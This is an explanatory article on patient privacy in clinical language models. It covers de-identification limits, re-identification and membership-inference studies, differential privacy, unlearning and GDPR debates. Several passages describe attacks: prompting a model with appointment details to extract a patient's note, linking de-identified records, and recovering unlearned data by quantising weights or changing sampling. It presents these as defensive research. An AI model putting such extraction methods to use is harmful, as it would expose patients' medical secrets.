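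A missed name at the top of a note identifies the whole note, while a missed date reveals little. Dates made up 72% of the identifiers in the cancer notes, so a high overall recall can hide much poorer results for names or places. Results also depend on which identifiers are counted. Researchers reported that a language model had removed 99.2% of identifying characters from German clinical letters, but they counted only the patient's name, birth date, number and address. That figure leaves out dates of care and details of institutions, which made up 94% of the identifiers missed in *Morpheus* (2026), an evaluation of a Greek tool.

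Tools also do worse on records from unfamiliar hospitals. Burkin cites a test in which a trained model found 39% of the names in the nursing notes, while dictionary tools found 97%. In the Texas notes, language models often missed local terms such as "TCH", for Texas Children's Hospital, and the names of its buildings. When Palacios and colleagues listed such terms in the instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 48 of the 61 it had missed, although it also removed more ordinary text.

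The human annotators had missed some of these terms as well. The language models flagged 414 items that were not in the annotators' answer key, and an expert who reviewed 49 of them found that all were genuine identifiers. Published recall can be too high because identifiers that both the tool and the annotators missed are not counted. Published precision can be too low because genuine identifiers that the tool found but the annotators missed are counted as errors.

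De-identification protects some patients less than others. *In the Name of Fairness* (2023) tested how well de-identification methods find names in clinical notes. Most methods showed significant performance gaps along most of the demographic dimensions tested, which included race and how common the name was. Retraining reduced the gaps. An uncommon name is also easier to trace to one person, so the patients whose names are missed most often may be the easiest to identify.

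Replacing identifiers with realistic substitutes, instead of blanks, offers some protection when a tool misses one. If the tool changes most names to invented ones, a reader who sees "Ruth Calder" in the records or in a model's output can't tell whether the name is invented or a real one that the tool missed. But a substitute may happen to match the name of a real person, who then appears to have someone else's disease. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) describes an open tool of this kind but does not claim that its output meets the Safe Harbor standard.

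### What the remaining details reveal

Even with every identifier removed, a record still describes one person's life. HHS gives the example of a patient who gave birth to an unusually large number of babies at once. The press reported the birth, so anyone could match the record to the mother. In another example, an employee recognises a relative's record from the sequence of operations it lists.

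Ordinary news reports can be enough to re-identify patients. Palacios and colleagues cite a study of hospital discharge data from Washington State that had no names or addresses but did list the hospital, diagnosis and doctor. Researchers used news stories to match 35 of 81 named patients to a single record each.

Dates can identify someone even after a tool has changed them. *TIDE 2.0* shifts all of a patient's dates by the same amount, which preserves the gaps between visits for research. Someone who knows that a patient had appointments 12 and then 45 days apart could look for that pattern, and one known date would reveal how far the tool had shifted all the others. Few people other than relatives, employers and insurers would know this much.

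Before releasing a de-identified document, a hospital can test whether someone could still link it to the patient. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) simulates an attacker who uses language models to extract clues from a de-identified summary and compare them with a list of candidates. This produces a shortlist that contains the real patient with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the shortlist is too short, the hospital removes more details or withholds the document. Guidance from Ontario's privacy regulator uses a risk threshold of 0.09, which corresponds to a shortlist of about 11 people.

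### A re-identification test in New York

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradox of De-identification* that better removal tools cannot solve the problem, because the medical content that makes a note useful is related to who the patient is. They collected 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and removed the identifiers with Philter, an established tool.

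They then fine-tuned BERT to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient lived in a richer or poorer area, and the year and month of the note. For patients who were not in the training data, the model predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. Its AUROC for borough was 0.59 when given only the diagnosis, 0.78 with the de-identified note and 0.83 with the original note. Removing the identifiers therefore hid little of what the notes revealed about where patients lived. Some of the remaining information may have come from identifiers that Philter missed, or from differences in wording between the system's three sites.

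In the second stage, a simulated attacker searched a patient database for people who matched the predictions and picked one at random. The chance of success is

P(identified) = P(patient is in the matching group) × 1/(size of the group).

If a group of 30 people includes the right patient 10% of the time, an attacker who picks one member at random has about a 0.33% chance of choosing that patient. Jiang and colleagues' best result was 0.34%, about 37 times the rate when the attacker guessed the most common value of each fact.

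A rate of 0.34% means about one guess in 294 is right, and the attacker does not know which one. The attacker also needs a database of all the hospital's patients, including their insurance and when they visited, and few outsiders have one. Jiang and colleagues respond that a real attacker could narrow the group further using social media or web searches, which would make 0.34% an underestimate. This is plausible for someone determined to identify one patient, but much less so for someone trying to identify thousands.

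They also apply the rate to 278 million Americans in urban areas and conclude that accepting that rate would expose more than 800,000 people. This does not follow from the experiment. In a population a thousand times as large, about a thousand times as many people would match each set of predictions, so a random pick among them would be correct about a thousandth as often.

The main argument for the existing standard appears in HHS guidance that predates this study. To identify someone, an attacker needs details that single the person out, a source that links those details to a name, and a way to match the two. Laboratory results may be unique, but they rarely appear next to a name outside healthcare. HHS quotes estimates that a full birth date, sex and five-digit postcode are unique for more than half of US residents, but a birth year, sex and three-digit postcode are unique for only 0.04%.

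HHS also holds that a hospital can know about re-identification studies without having actual knowledge that its own data are identifiable. Safe Harbor is meant to be simple, and a hospital does not have to assume that every recipient has a researcher's skills. That reasoning is weaker now because BERT is small and free, and Jiang and colleagues did better than guessing with as few as 1,000 training notes, though each note had to be labelled with the correct answers.

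The defence works best for ordinary patients against attackers who do not know them. It does not help Calder, whose husband already knows her age, her cough and the date of her appointment. The average of 0.34% is also a poor guide for a patient with a very rare disease, who may be the only person in the matching group.

### Membership tests on de-identified notes

Someone who already has a patient's note can remove its identifiers and test whether the note was in a model's training data. Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not enough*, ran this kind of membership test on a classifier that assigns diagnosis codes to discharge summaries. They trained the classifier on 8,066 de-identified summaries from MIMIC-III, and the test reached an AUROC of 0.79.

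This is close to a worst case, because the researchers built the test using the classifier's own training and test notes, which an outsider would not have. They also did not train a classifier on notes with the names left in, so the result does not show whether de-identification reduced the risk. They cite an earlier experiment on a language model in which a membership test worked about equally well with real names and with replacements.

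When the classifier saw at most 1,500 tokens of each note instead of 4,000, the AUROC fell slightly, to 0.76, but the classifier also became less accurate.

### Synthetic records as a substitute

Some developers replace real records with artificial ones, for example by having a language model rewrite each note. Sarkar and colleagues used software to extract up to 1,000 key phrases from each real summary, then told GPT-3.5 to write a 2,250-word description of a patient that included the phrases in the same order. They trained a classifier on these descriptions and tested whether it revealed which real summaries had been used to produce them.

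The synthetic notes were nearly as useful as the real ones but hardly more private. The membership test scored between 0.71 and 0.74, compared with 0.75 for a classifier trained on the same number of real notes. This is unsurprising, since each synthetic note described one real patient and kept that patient's distinctive phrases in sequence.

The other method is to train a generator on many real records and have it produce synthetic ones. Generators of coded histories increasingly work like language models, predicting each event from the ones before it. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, point out that such a generator can memorise a patient's history just as a language model memorises a passage. If it does, some of the synthetic records may be copies of real ones.

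Developers of synthetic patient data already test for this, but their tests are hard to compare. The four prominent generators that Stibbe and colleagues reviewed each came with a membership test. One test ignored the order of events and measured how far each real patient was from the nearest synthetic one. Another trained a classifier on the predictions of an imitation model. All four tests reported average risk, not the risk to each patient.

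Stibbe and colleagues propose two further tests, both for each patient separately. The developer can give the generator the start of a real history and check how much of the rest it reproduces. The developer can also add a random label, A or B, to each patient's record before training. Nothing in the history predicts the label, so a generator that consistently gets it right must have memorised it. The score is

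μ = 2π − 1,

where π is the probability that the model gives to the correct label when choosing between the two. A score of 0 is a coin toss and 1 is certainty.

To check that the tests work, the researchers trained a small model on only 1,000 patients, for far longer than is sensible. The average score was 0.97 for those patients and almost exactly 0 for 28,560 others. With enough context, the model also reproduced the training patients' histories almost perfectly. These results show that the tests can detect severe memorisation, but they don't show how much a normally trained generator memorises. The audit of a medical-history model described earlier, which also used random labels, found only a weak trace of memorisation.

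A hospital that trains a language model on synthetic notes has to audit the note generator first. If the generator has memorised a passage from a real record and repeats it in many synthetic notes, that passage will appear many times in the language model's training data. The model could then reproduce a real patient's words even though its developers never trained it on real records.

### What a model can still reproduce

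De-identification has little effect on word-for-word copying. Me-LLaMA reproduced passages from hospital notes even though its training notes contained no names. De-identification does make it harder to use the model to look up a particular person. With names and dates removed from the training notes, Calder's husband could not look her up with the kind of appointment prompt that Ronaghi and colleagues used, unless the de-identification software had missed her name.

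Even if names were removed before training, someone who found the first paragraph of a patient's referral letter could still get the rest by asking the model to continue it. He would already know whose letter it was, so the missing name would not protect her. A stranger who received the same output by chance would learn that a 47-year-old woman was hiding an HIV diagnosis from her husband, but would probably have no way to find out who she was.

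## Limiting what a model can learn from one person

Removing names makes a copied passage harder to trace, but the model can still copy it. Differential privacy changes the training process to limit how much any one record can influence the finished model, so a model trained with Ruth Calder's note is hard to tell apart from one trained without it.

### The definition

Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the standard definition. A training method M that involves some randomness satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible outcomes,

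Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The outcome is a trained model, and S might be the set of models that would complete Calder's note correctly. If D contains her note and D′ does not, the probability that training on D produces such a model is at most e^ε times the probability for D′, plus a small allowance δ. Smaller ε and δ give more privacy. If both were zero, no record could influence the model, so it would learn nothing from the data.

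ε is easy to misread because it is an exponent. At ε = 1 the two probabilities can differ by a factor of 2.7, and at ε = 8 by a factor of almost 3,000. The table, which leaves out δ, shows how well someone could tell whether Calder's note was in the training data.

| ε | Largest factor | Highest certainty an attacker can reach, starting from 50% | Most members a test can detect with 1% false alarms |
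|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

The limit holds however much the attacker already knows and whatever attack they use, including ones not yet invented. It also covers anything later produced from the model, such as the text it generates, as long as nobody uses the original records again.

Differential privacy does not stop a model from inferring a patient's condition, because the model can still learn from other patients' notes that symptoms like Calder's suggest HIV. The guarantee also covers only the data used in the stage of training where differential privacy is applied. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a language model trained with differential privacy, points out that private fine-tuning does not erase what a model memorised earlier.

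A model can also help an attacker connect records that the model never trained on. In *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026) used public models to match de-identified chest X-rays with reports that an attacker might hold separately. When they narrowed the candidates on one dataset by sex, age band and X-ray view, 68% of the best model's 100 most confident matches were correct. The figure fell to 37% with a larger collection of reports. None of the fine-tuning procedures they tried on another model made matching less successful than with the public version. Differential privacy cannot prevent this attack, because the attacker already has both sets of records.

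### Clipping and noise

The usual training method is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). In ordinary training, the program takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for them, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust each parameter to lower the penalty. DP-SGD calculates a separate gradient g for each example and shrinks, or clips, any that is too long:

clipped g = g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).

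Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and C is the maximum length allowed. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 from an unusual note shrinks to 1, while one of length 0.4 from a routine note stays the same. The program then adds up the clipped gradients of the B examples in the batch, adds noise, and updates the parameters θ:

new θ = old θ − (η/B) × (sum of clipped gradients + noise).

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The noise is a random number for each parameter, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of σC. Clipping prevents any example from changing the sum by more than C, and the noise hides a change of that size.

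Each training step still reveals a little, so the developer has to account for the privacy loss over all of training. That loss depends on the amount of noise, the number of steps and the chance that a given record is in a given batch. Developers usually choose ε and δ first and then calculate the noise they need.

VaultGemma's settings show why private training takes so much computation. The model has a billion parameters, and its developers set σ to 0.61. Across all the parameters, the noise has a total length of about 0.61 × √1,000,000,000 × C, or 19,000C. A batch of 1,000 examples could contribute at most 1,000C, so the noise would be at least 19 times as large. Google used batches of about 518,000 sequences and trained the model on 2,048 specialised chips. Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement adds that the noise makes training less stable.

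Training only an adapter reduces the noise added for privacy because an adapter has far fewer parameters than the full model. *Learning to Diagnose Privately* (Bhattacharjee, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that larger adapters improved accuracy in ordinary fine-tuning but reduced it in private fine-tuning with a fixed ε.

### One note or one patient

The definition protects one record, and the developer decides what counts as a record. If each note is a record, a patient with many notes gets less protection than a patient with one. Chua and colleagues give a simple bound for a person with k records:

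ε for the person = kε, and δ for the person = δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The family-medicine model that Ronaghi and colleagues tested used an average of 14 notes per patient. Had its developers trained it with ε = 1 per note, the bound for a patient with 14 notes would have been ε = 14, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of about 1.2 million. The allowance δ would also have grown by a factor of about 700,000, so a common choice of δ = 10⁻⁵ per note would exceed 1 for the patient and guarantee nothing. Tighter calculations exist for DP-SGD, but a per-note guarantee can still be much weaker for the patients who visit most often.

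An average also hides large differences between people. In the Enron emails that Chua and colleagues used, senders had an average of 13.2 emails in the training data, but the median was 2 and the maximum was 5,049.

A developer can give each person equal protection in two ways. One is to use at most k records from each person and add enough noise to cover all k. The other is to sample people instead of records, average the gradients of each person's records, and clip that average. Chua and colleagues tested both on a small version of GPT-2. With up to 10 emails per sender, perplexity was 19.5 without privacy, 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1, the strongest protection. Roughly speaking, the model gave the correct next token a probability of 5.1% without privacy and 2.8% at ε = 1. Using only 5 emails per sender slightly improved the result at ε = 1, because less noise was needed.

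Protecting each patient's file does not fully protect facts about that patient in other people's files. If Calder's husband tells his own doctor about her diagnosis, the guarantee for her file does not cover his doctor's note. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) avoids a similar problem in the Enron archive by leaving out received and forwarded emails, since records with several authors need a more complex method.

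### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma privately from the start on the 13 trillion tokens it had used for an earlier model, Gemma 2. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. This is a strong guarantee for a single sequence, but it is weaker for a person whose data fills more than one. A long document may fill several sequences, and the developers sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately. The simple bound multiplies ε by the number of copies, so ε for a sequence that appeared seven times would be 14.

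The developers tested the model on about a million training passages, giving it 50 tokens from each and checking whether it reproduced the next 50. They found no exact copies and no near-copies, defined as continuations within 10% of the original. All the non-private Gemma models they compared showed some memorisation. Google had filtered some personal information out of the training data, but the earlier models had similar filtering, so filtering alone does not explain the difference.

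VaultGemma is much less capable than Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

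Its developers compare it to non-private models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap may come from Gemma 3's newer training methods rather than from privacy.

Since VaultGemma, no larger language model appears to have been privately pretrained. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, June 2026) presented the software behind VaultGemma as a tool for private fine-tuning, which is closer than pretraining to what a hospital would do.

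### Private training on clinical text

How much private fine-tuning reduces a model's performance depends heavily on the task. Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, trained models with a billion parameters to assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes to discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. They compared three private methods. The first trained the final model directly with DP-SGD. The second trained a larger model privately, used it to write synthetic notes, and trained the final model on those. The third, distillation, also used a second private model to score the synthetic notes, and the final model learned from that model's predictions.

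The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of assigned codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the model finds. The maximum is 1, and the model without privacy protection scored 0.52.

| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD directly | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Synthetic notes only | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Distillation | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

Even the best private model scored more than a third lower than the model trained without noise, and it took at least 38 hours to train instead of three. Membership tests on the private models did no better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.51. But the test scored only 0.57 on the model trained without noise, so there was little leakage for the noise to remove. The test also used no reference models and reported only an average, which could hide a few exposed patients.

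Bhattacharjee and colleagues report a much smaller loss. They trained small BERT models on 20,883 chest X-ray reports to mark which of 14 findings were present. F1 scores reached 0.89 at ε = 10, compared with 0.90 for an adapter trained without differential privacy and about 0.96 when they trained every parameter. Most of the loss therefore came from using an adapter rather than from the noise added for privacy.

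Several features of this study make the result look better than it would in most clinical work. A radiology report usually states its findings outright, whereas a discharge summary describes a whole hospital stay. The score also gives credit for correctly marking findings as absent, and most findings are absent. The researchers treated answers produced by software as correct. They class ε = 10 as weak privacy, and their printed noise formula omits the number of training steps. If they used it as printed, the true ε is probably well above 10. They ran no membership tests, although they found that privately trained models completed reports less faithfully. One strength is that they merged each patient's reports into one record, which brings the guarantee closer to protecting the patient.

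*LLM-CEG* (2026) shows that ordinary fine-tuning damaged a clinical model's general English more than private fine-tuning did. On 50 general sentences with no clinical content, models trained with ε of 0.5, 2 and 8 had perplexities between 120 and 122, compared with 180 for a non-private model. The choice of ε hardly affected quality on this test, but the test did not measure which model was better at medicine.

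Average prediction scores can also hide false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products that did not exist when it was first trained. When the model then wrote articles about those products, 37.7% of its claims were correct after fine-tuning without differential privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 did not improve its accuracy on the new products.

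Private models often had better perplexity than the non-private one but still made more false claims. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise spreads probability over more possible next tokens, some of them wrong, and that a private model learns a fact only if it appears several times. The method is meant to hide facts found in only one record, so a hospital's private model may not learn a treatment described in only one patient's notes, and may invent one instead. Better public training can recover some of the lost quality. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* reduced perplexity on mathematical web text by about 13% at ε = 1 by choosing which public texts to train on first.

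The best evidence that private training protects individual patients comes from medical classifiers. Knolle and colleagues repeated their patient-level audit on electrocardiogram and mammogram models trained with different values of ε. The attack became less successful as ε fell, including on the most exposed patients. At ε = 1, however, some patients' scores exceeded the maximum that the guarantee allows for a single record. The guarantee still held, because it applies to each record separately and many patients had several. The mammogram dataset, for example, has about 18 images per patient. Knolle and colleagues conclude that full protection requires a guarantee for each patient. They tuned their training settings only at ε = 100, so the private models could probably have been more accurate.

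### Low leakage under a weak bound

A bound at ε = 8 allows an almost perfect membership test, yet actual tests on models trained with differential privacy usually detect little. One reason is that the bound must hold even for the most revealing record possible and an attacker who may know every other record. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) adds that DP-SGD protects against someone who holds the model's parameters, while users of a deployed model see only its output. This difference disappears if the hospital releases the parameters.

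Clipping also helps at any ε because it reduces the influence of unusual notes, which a model would otherwise be most likely to memorise. In Dufour and Duncan's experiments, membership tests did no better at ε = 6 than at ε = 2.

The same bound protects some facts much better than others. Suppose one protected record contains a random nine-digit account number. Without that record, a model has about a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the number in a single guess. At ε = 8, the bound lets that chance grow by a factor of up to 2,981, to about three in a million, plus δ. That is still useful protection if δ is tiny. But if a model would guess HIV for 1% of patients without seeing their records, the same factor takes the limit past 100%. A value of ε that gives a bank meaningful protection for account numbers could therefore formally guarantee a hospital almost nothing about a diagnosis.

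A hospital that trains a model with differential privacy at ε = 8 should treat a failed attack as evidence about that attack only, because a stronger one could succeed without violating the privacy guarantee.

### Removing repeats and skipping tokens

Other protections are less demanding but have no mathematical guarantee. Deduplication, for example, removes repeated passages before training. It greatly reduced copying from web text in Kandpal and colleagues' experiments, but no recent test appears to compare the same clinical model trained with and without deduplication.

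Near-copies also reinforce memorisation, so removing only exact repeats from hospital notes would not be enough. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 28.7% of the continuous passages their model copied joined text from more than one of a patient's notes. A hospital would need to compare passages within each patient's file and treat those with small edits as repeats. One copy of each passage would still remain, and the model in that study also reproduced details that appeared in only one note.

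A second approach leaves some tokens, say one in four, out of the training penalty. The model still reads these tokens but is not trained to predict them. If it later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess the skipped tokens and is likely to diverge from the original. In the earlier example, the model reproduced the whole 30-token note in 4% of samples. If training skips seven of the tokens and the model gives each of those a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the figure drops to 0.07%.

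The program has to skip the same tokens each time a passage appears, or the model will learn the missing ones from other copies. The goldfish loss, which Hans and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the preceding words to decide which tokens to skip. Hans and colleagues reported much less word-for-word copying from Llama 2 models, with little effect on standard benchmarks. But changing the preceding words can change which tokens the program skips, so the method is weaker for notes that staff copy forward and edit.

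Skipping tokens also protects the exact wording of a record better than the facts in it. If the program skips "husband" in Calder's note, the model might still write that she asked that her partner not be told, which reveals the same secret.

### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is meant to remove a record from a model already trained on it. A common method is to train the model a little further to lower the probability of the unwanted text while preserving the model's performance on other text. This takes much less compute than retraining without the record, but it can hide the text instead of removing it, and it had mixed results in Szep and colleagues' comparison of four protections.

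Compressing a model can partly reverse unlearning. To save memory, developers often round each parameter to one of 16 values, which takes 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that on a test built from news articles, unlearned models kept about 13% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, but about 54% after rounding to 4 bits.

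The likely reason is that unlearning changes each parameter very little. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates changes of about 0.000001 in a model with 8 billion parameters, while neighbouring values after rounding are about 0.00084 apart. At those sizes, rounding would erase the change in all but about one parameter in 840. That study tested unlearning of dangerous biological knowledge, not personal records, but the rounding works the same way.

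*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on a Llama model. Rounding the model's weights to 8 bits did no harm, but rounding them to 4 bits brought back forgotten content, even in models that had passed an audit. No method combined thorough forgetting, good performance on other tasks and resistance to rounding.

A newer method, described in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), works better after the model's weights are rounded to 4 bits. Rounding raised the score for word-for-word memory of news articles from 1.1 to 5.8 and the score for knowledge of their content from 19.4 to 28.8. Neither score rose for books. Better methods may therefore be able to solve the problem of rounding.

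*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing how the program picks tokens from the model's predictions recovered far more unlearned private information than rounding did. With some training settings this attack recovered nothing, so the result of an audit depends on both the unlearning method and the attack. A hospital that has a model unlearn a patient's notes should run several kinds of attack on the compressed version it plans to use. Those tests require keeping a copy of the notes, which is awkward if the patient has asked the hospital to delete them.

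### Federated learning

Federated learning lets several hospitals train one model without pooling their records. A coordinator sends the current model to each hospital, which trains it on its own notes and returns only the changes to the parameters. The coordinator averages these changes and sends out the new version. This reduces the risk of a breach at a central database.

The updates themselves can reveal records. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that reconstruct training text from updates, and cites work in which a single update revealed substantial parts of the text. A dishonest coordinator, or anyone who intercepts the updates, could therefore recover parts of patients' notes before training has finished.

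Federated learning also does not stop the finished model from memorising. In its simplest form, each hospital calculates the gradient for its own notes, and the coordinator averages the gradients, weighted by the number of notes. The result is the same as if all the notes had been on one computer, so the model can store the same passages. Knolle and colleagues point out that federated learning does not prevent membership tests either, because they need only the finished model.

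Hospitals can combine federated learning with differential privacy by clipping the updates and adding noise to them. Aroua and colleagues cite a breast-cancer detection project that did this. If each hospital adds enough noise before sending its update, the privacy guarantee covers both the update and the finished model. The model still loses accuracy, just as a model trained privately in a single place does.

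## When the law treats a trained model as personal data

A hospital that wants to train a model on patients' notes faces three legal questions: whether it may use the notes for training, whether privacy law applies to the finished model, and whether a particular output is an unlawful disclosure. The answers can differ. If Ruth Calder's clinic trains on her note without a valid legal basis, it breaks European law even if the model retains nothing about her. If the training was lawful but an output later reveals her HIV test to her husband, the clinic may still be liable for the disclosure.

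Regulators and courts disagree most about whether a finished model's parameters count as personal data under the GDPR. If they do, the clinic needs a legal basis just to store the model or send it to another hospital, and Calder can ask the clinic to erase whatever the model holds about her. If they do not, the GDPR does not restrict who receives the model.

### The European test

In 2024 the Irish data-protection regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the legal definition of personal data. The EDPB replied in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it depends on the model.

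A model designed to give out personal data from its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous. Other models may still have absorbed personal data in their parameters. The EDPB considers such a model anonymous only if the likelihood that anyone could extract personal data directly from the parameters or obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant for every person in the training data. This assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time, the available technology and what else they may know.

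The test concerns information about people, so word-for-word overlap is only indirect evidence. The family-medicine model that Ronaghi and colleagues trained would almost certainly fail it, because the model reproduced text specific to individual patients when given only the details in an appointment reminder.

A good average result is not enough to pass the legal test, because the test applies to each person. The EDPB includes membership inference among the attacks that developers should test for, and Knolle and colleagues showed that a few patients can be highly exposed even when the average risk is low. It is less clear that one successful membership inference makes a model personal data, since the attacker must already have the patient's record. The case for treating the model as personal data is strongest when being in the training set itself reveals a diagnosis.

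The developer has to supply the evidence. Regulators can look at how it chose and cleaned the data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how well the model withstood attacks. The EDPB warns that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks tried. It also suggests comparing the amount of training data with the number of parameters. Revolut's PRAGMA has a better case on that measure than the family-medicine model, which had far more parameters per training record. If the documentation does not show that the developer's measures worked, the regulator can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability rule without proving that the model leaks.

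Regulators may also expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of one that anyone can download. A hospital could therefore reasonably claim that its internal model is anonymous, but lose that claim if it published the model's parameters.

### Permission to train

The opinion does not analyse the GDPR's special rules for health data, which matter most to a hospital. These rules prohibit using health data unless an exception applies, such as the patient's explicit consent or scientific research that EU or national law permits with safeguards. The hospital also needs one of the legal bases required for using any personal data.

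Payment records are not automatically in this specially protected category, so a bank may be able to rely on its legitimate interests. The bank must show that its interest is real and lawful, that no less intrusive method would serve it, and that customers' interests do not outweigh it. Customers' reasonable expectations count in this balance, and someone who writes to a bank about a late payment may not expect the bank to train a model on the message.

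A customer's message to a bank may also mention an illness. The EDPB cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when collecting them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition on processing sensitive data, unless an exception applies. A bank that trains on unfiltered customer messages therefore cannot assume that a legitimate interest is enough.

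### Hamburg's objection

Five months before the opinion, one German regulator had reached a different conclusion. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, argues that language models store no personal data. On this view, people's rights to access, correction and erasure apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not to the model inside it.

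Part of Hamburg's argument concerns how models process text. Before training, software splits a name such as Mia Müller into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model then learns how likely each fragment is to follow others in a given context. Hamburg contrasts these fragments with an internet address or a vehicle identification number, which is assigned to identify a particular device or car and so, indirectly, a person.

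This does not show that the information is gone. An ordinary text file also stores a name as a series of numbers, and a file of patients' notes is still personal data. The important question is whether someone can recover the fragments in the right order, with the right facts attached. Hamburg's analysis describes a model that has learned only general patterns, but the experiments on clinical notes show that a model can also store particular passages.

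EU case law disregards means of identification that are illegal or that take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. The Hamburg regulator also considers that attacks on language models could be both illegal and disproportionately demanding, because they require expertise and an attacker can confirm a match only by comparing the output with the training data. It discounts the $200 Nasr and colleagues spent extracting text from ChatGPT, since that covered the queries but not the researchers' work or the nine terabytes of text they searched.

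This point is reasonable for a general chatbot trained on web text but much weaker for a hospital model. Calder's husband already knows her name and when she saw the doctor, and he may believe the model's answer without checking it. The hospital holds both the model and the original notes, so it can verify a match with almost no effort. Under the GDPR, the developer's own means of identifying someone count as well as an outsider's.

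The practical disagreement is mainly about storing and sharing the model, and about whether people's data protection rights apply to the model itself. Hamburg accepts that fine-tuned models have sometimes reproduced training data. It recommends synthetic data for fine-tuning where suitable, and says organisations should use filters and other measures to prevent extraction. It also agrees that training on personal data must comply with the GDPR, as must a chatbot's output.

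Other authorities and lawyers have taken positions closer to the EDPB's. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the state's regulator expects providers to assess whether third parties could receive personal data as output. The law firm VISCHER treats the prompt as the means of identification and would assess for each application how likely anyone is to use that prompt. This approach fits the evidence on clinical models well, because a relative could write the appointment prompt much more easily than one containing a dozen laboratory results.

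A hospital would be unwise to rely on the Hamburg position alone, because Hamburg published it as a discussion paper and national regulators are supposed to take the utmost account of the EDPB's opinion.

### French guidance and changes to the GDPR

France's regulator, the CNIL, turned the EDPB's test into more practical guidance in 2025. It expects developers to look for signs that a model may have memorised personal data, test it with extraction attacks where necessary, and document the result. It also distinguishes a model from the system built around it, so if an organisation can show that strong access controls and filters leave users no realistic way to obtain the personal data in a model, the GDPR might not apply to the use of that system. It would still apply to whoever holds the model.

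The same classification will affect research under the European Health Data Space, an EU law on sharing health records. From March 2029, approved users will be able to train algorithms on many kinds of health data inside secure computing environments, but may take out only non-personal data. A model that had memorised patients' notes would therefore have to stay in that environment.

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The draft would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train AI. It would also make an exception for sensitive data that remain in a training set or model despite efforts to keep them out. A developer that found such data would have to remove them or, if that took disproportionate effort, prevent the model from revealing them.

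The Commission therefore assumes in its draft that a model can contain personal data, contrary to Hamburg's view. The exception would be of little help to a hospital that deliberately trains on patients' notes, because it covers sensitive data left in by accident. The amendments are not yet law, and the member states oppose the Commission's proposed change to the definition of personal data.

### Song lyrics as a parallel

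Courts have faced a similar question in copyright cases about whether a model that can reproduce a text contains a copy of it. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. A Munich regional court (LG München I) ruled largely in GEMA's favour in November 2025.

The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), relies on comparing ChatGPT's output with song lyrics that OpenAI accepted were in the training data. GEMA's lawyers asked for the words of each song, using both the standard chatbot and custom versions with web search turned off, and received recognisable lyrics. The court held that texts this long and complex could not have appeared by chance.

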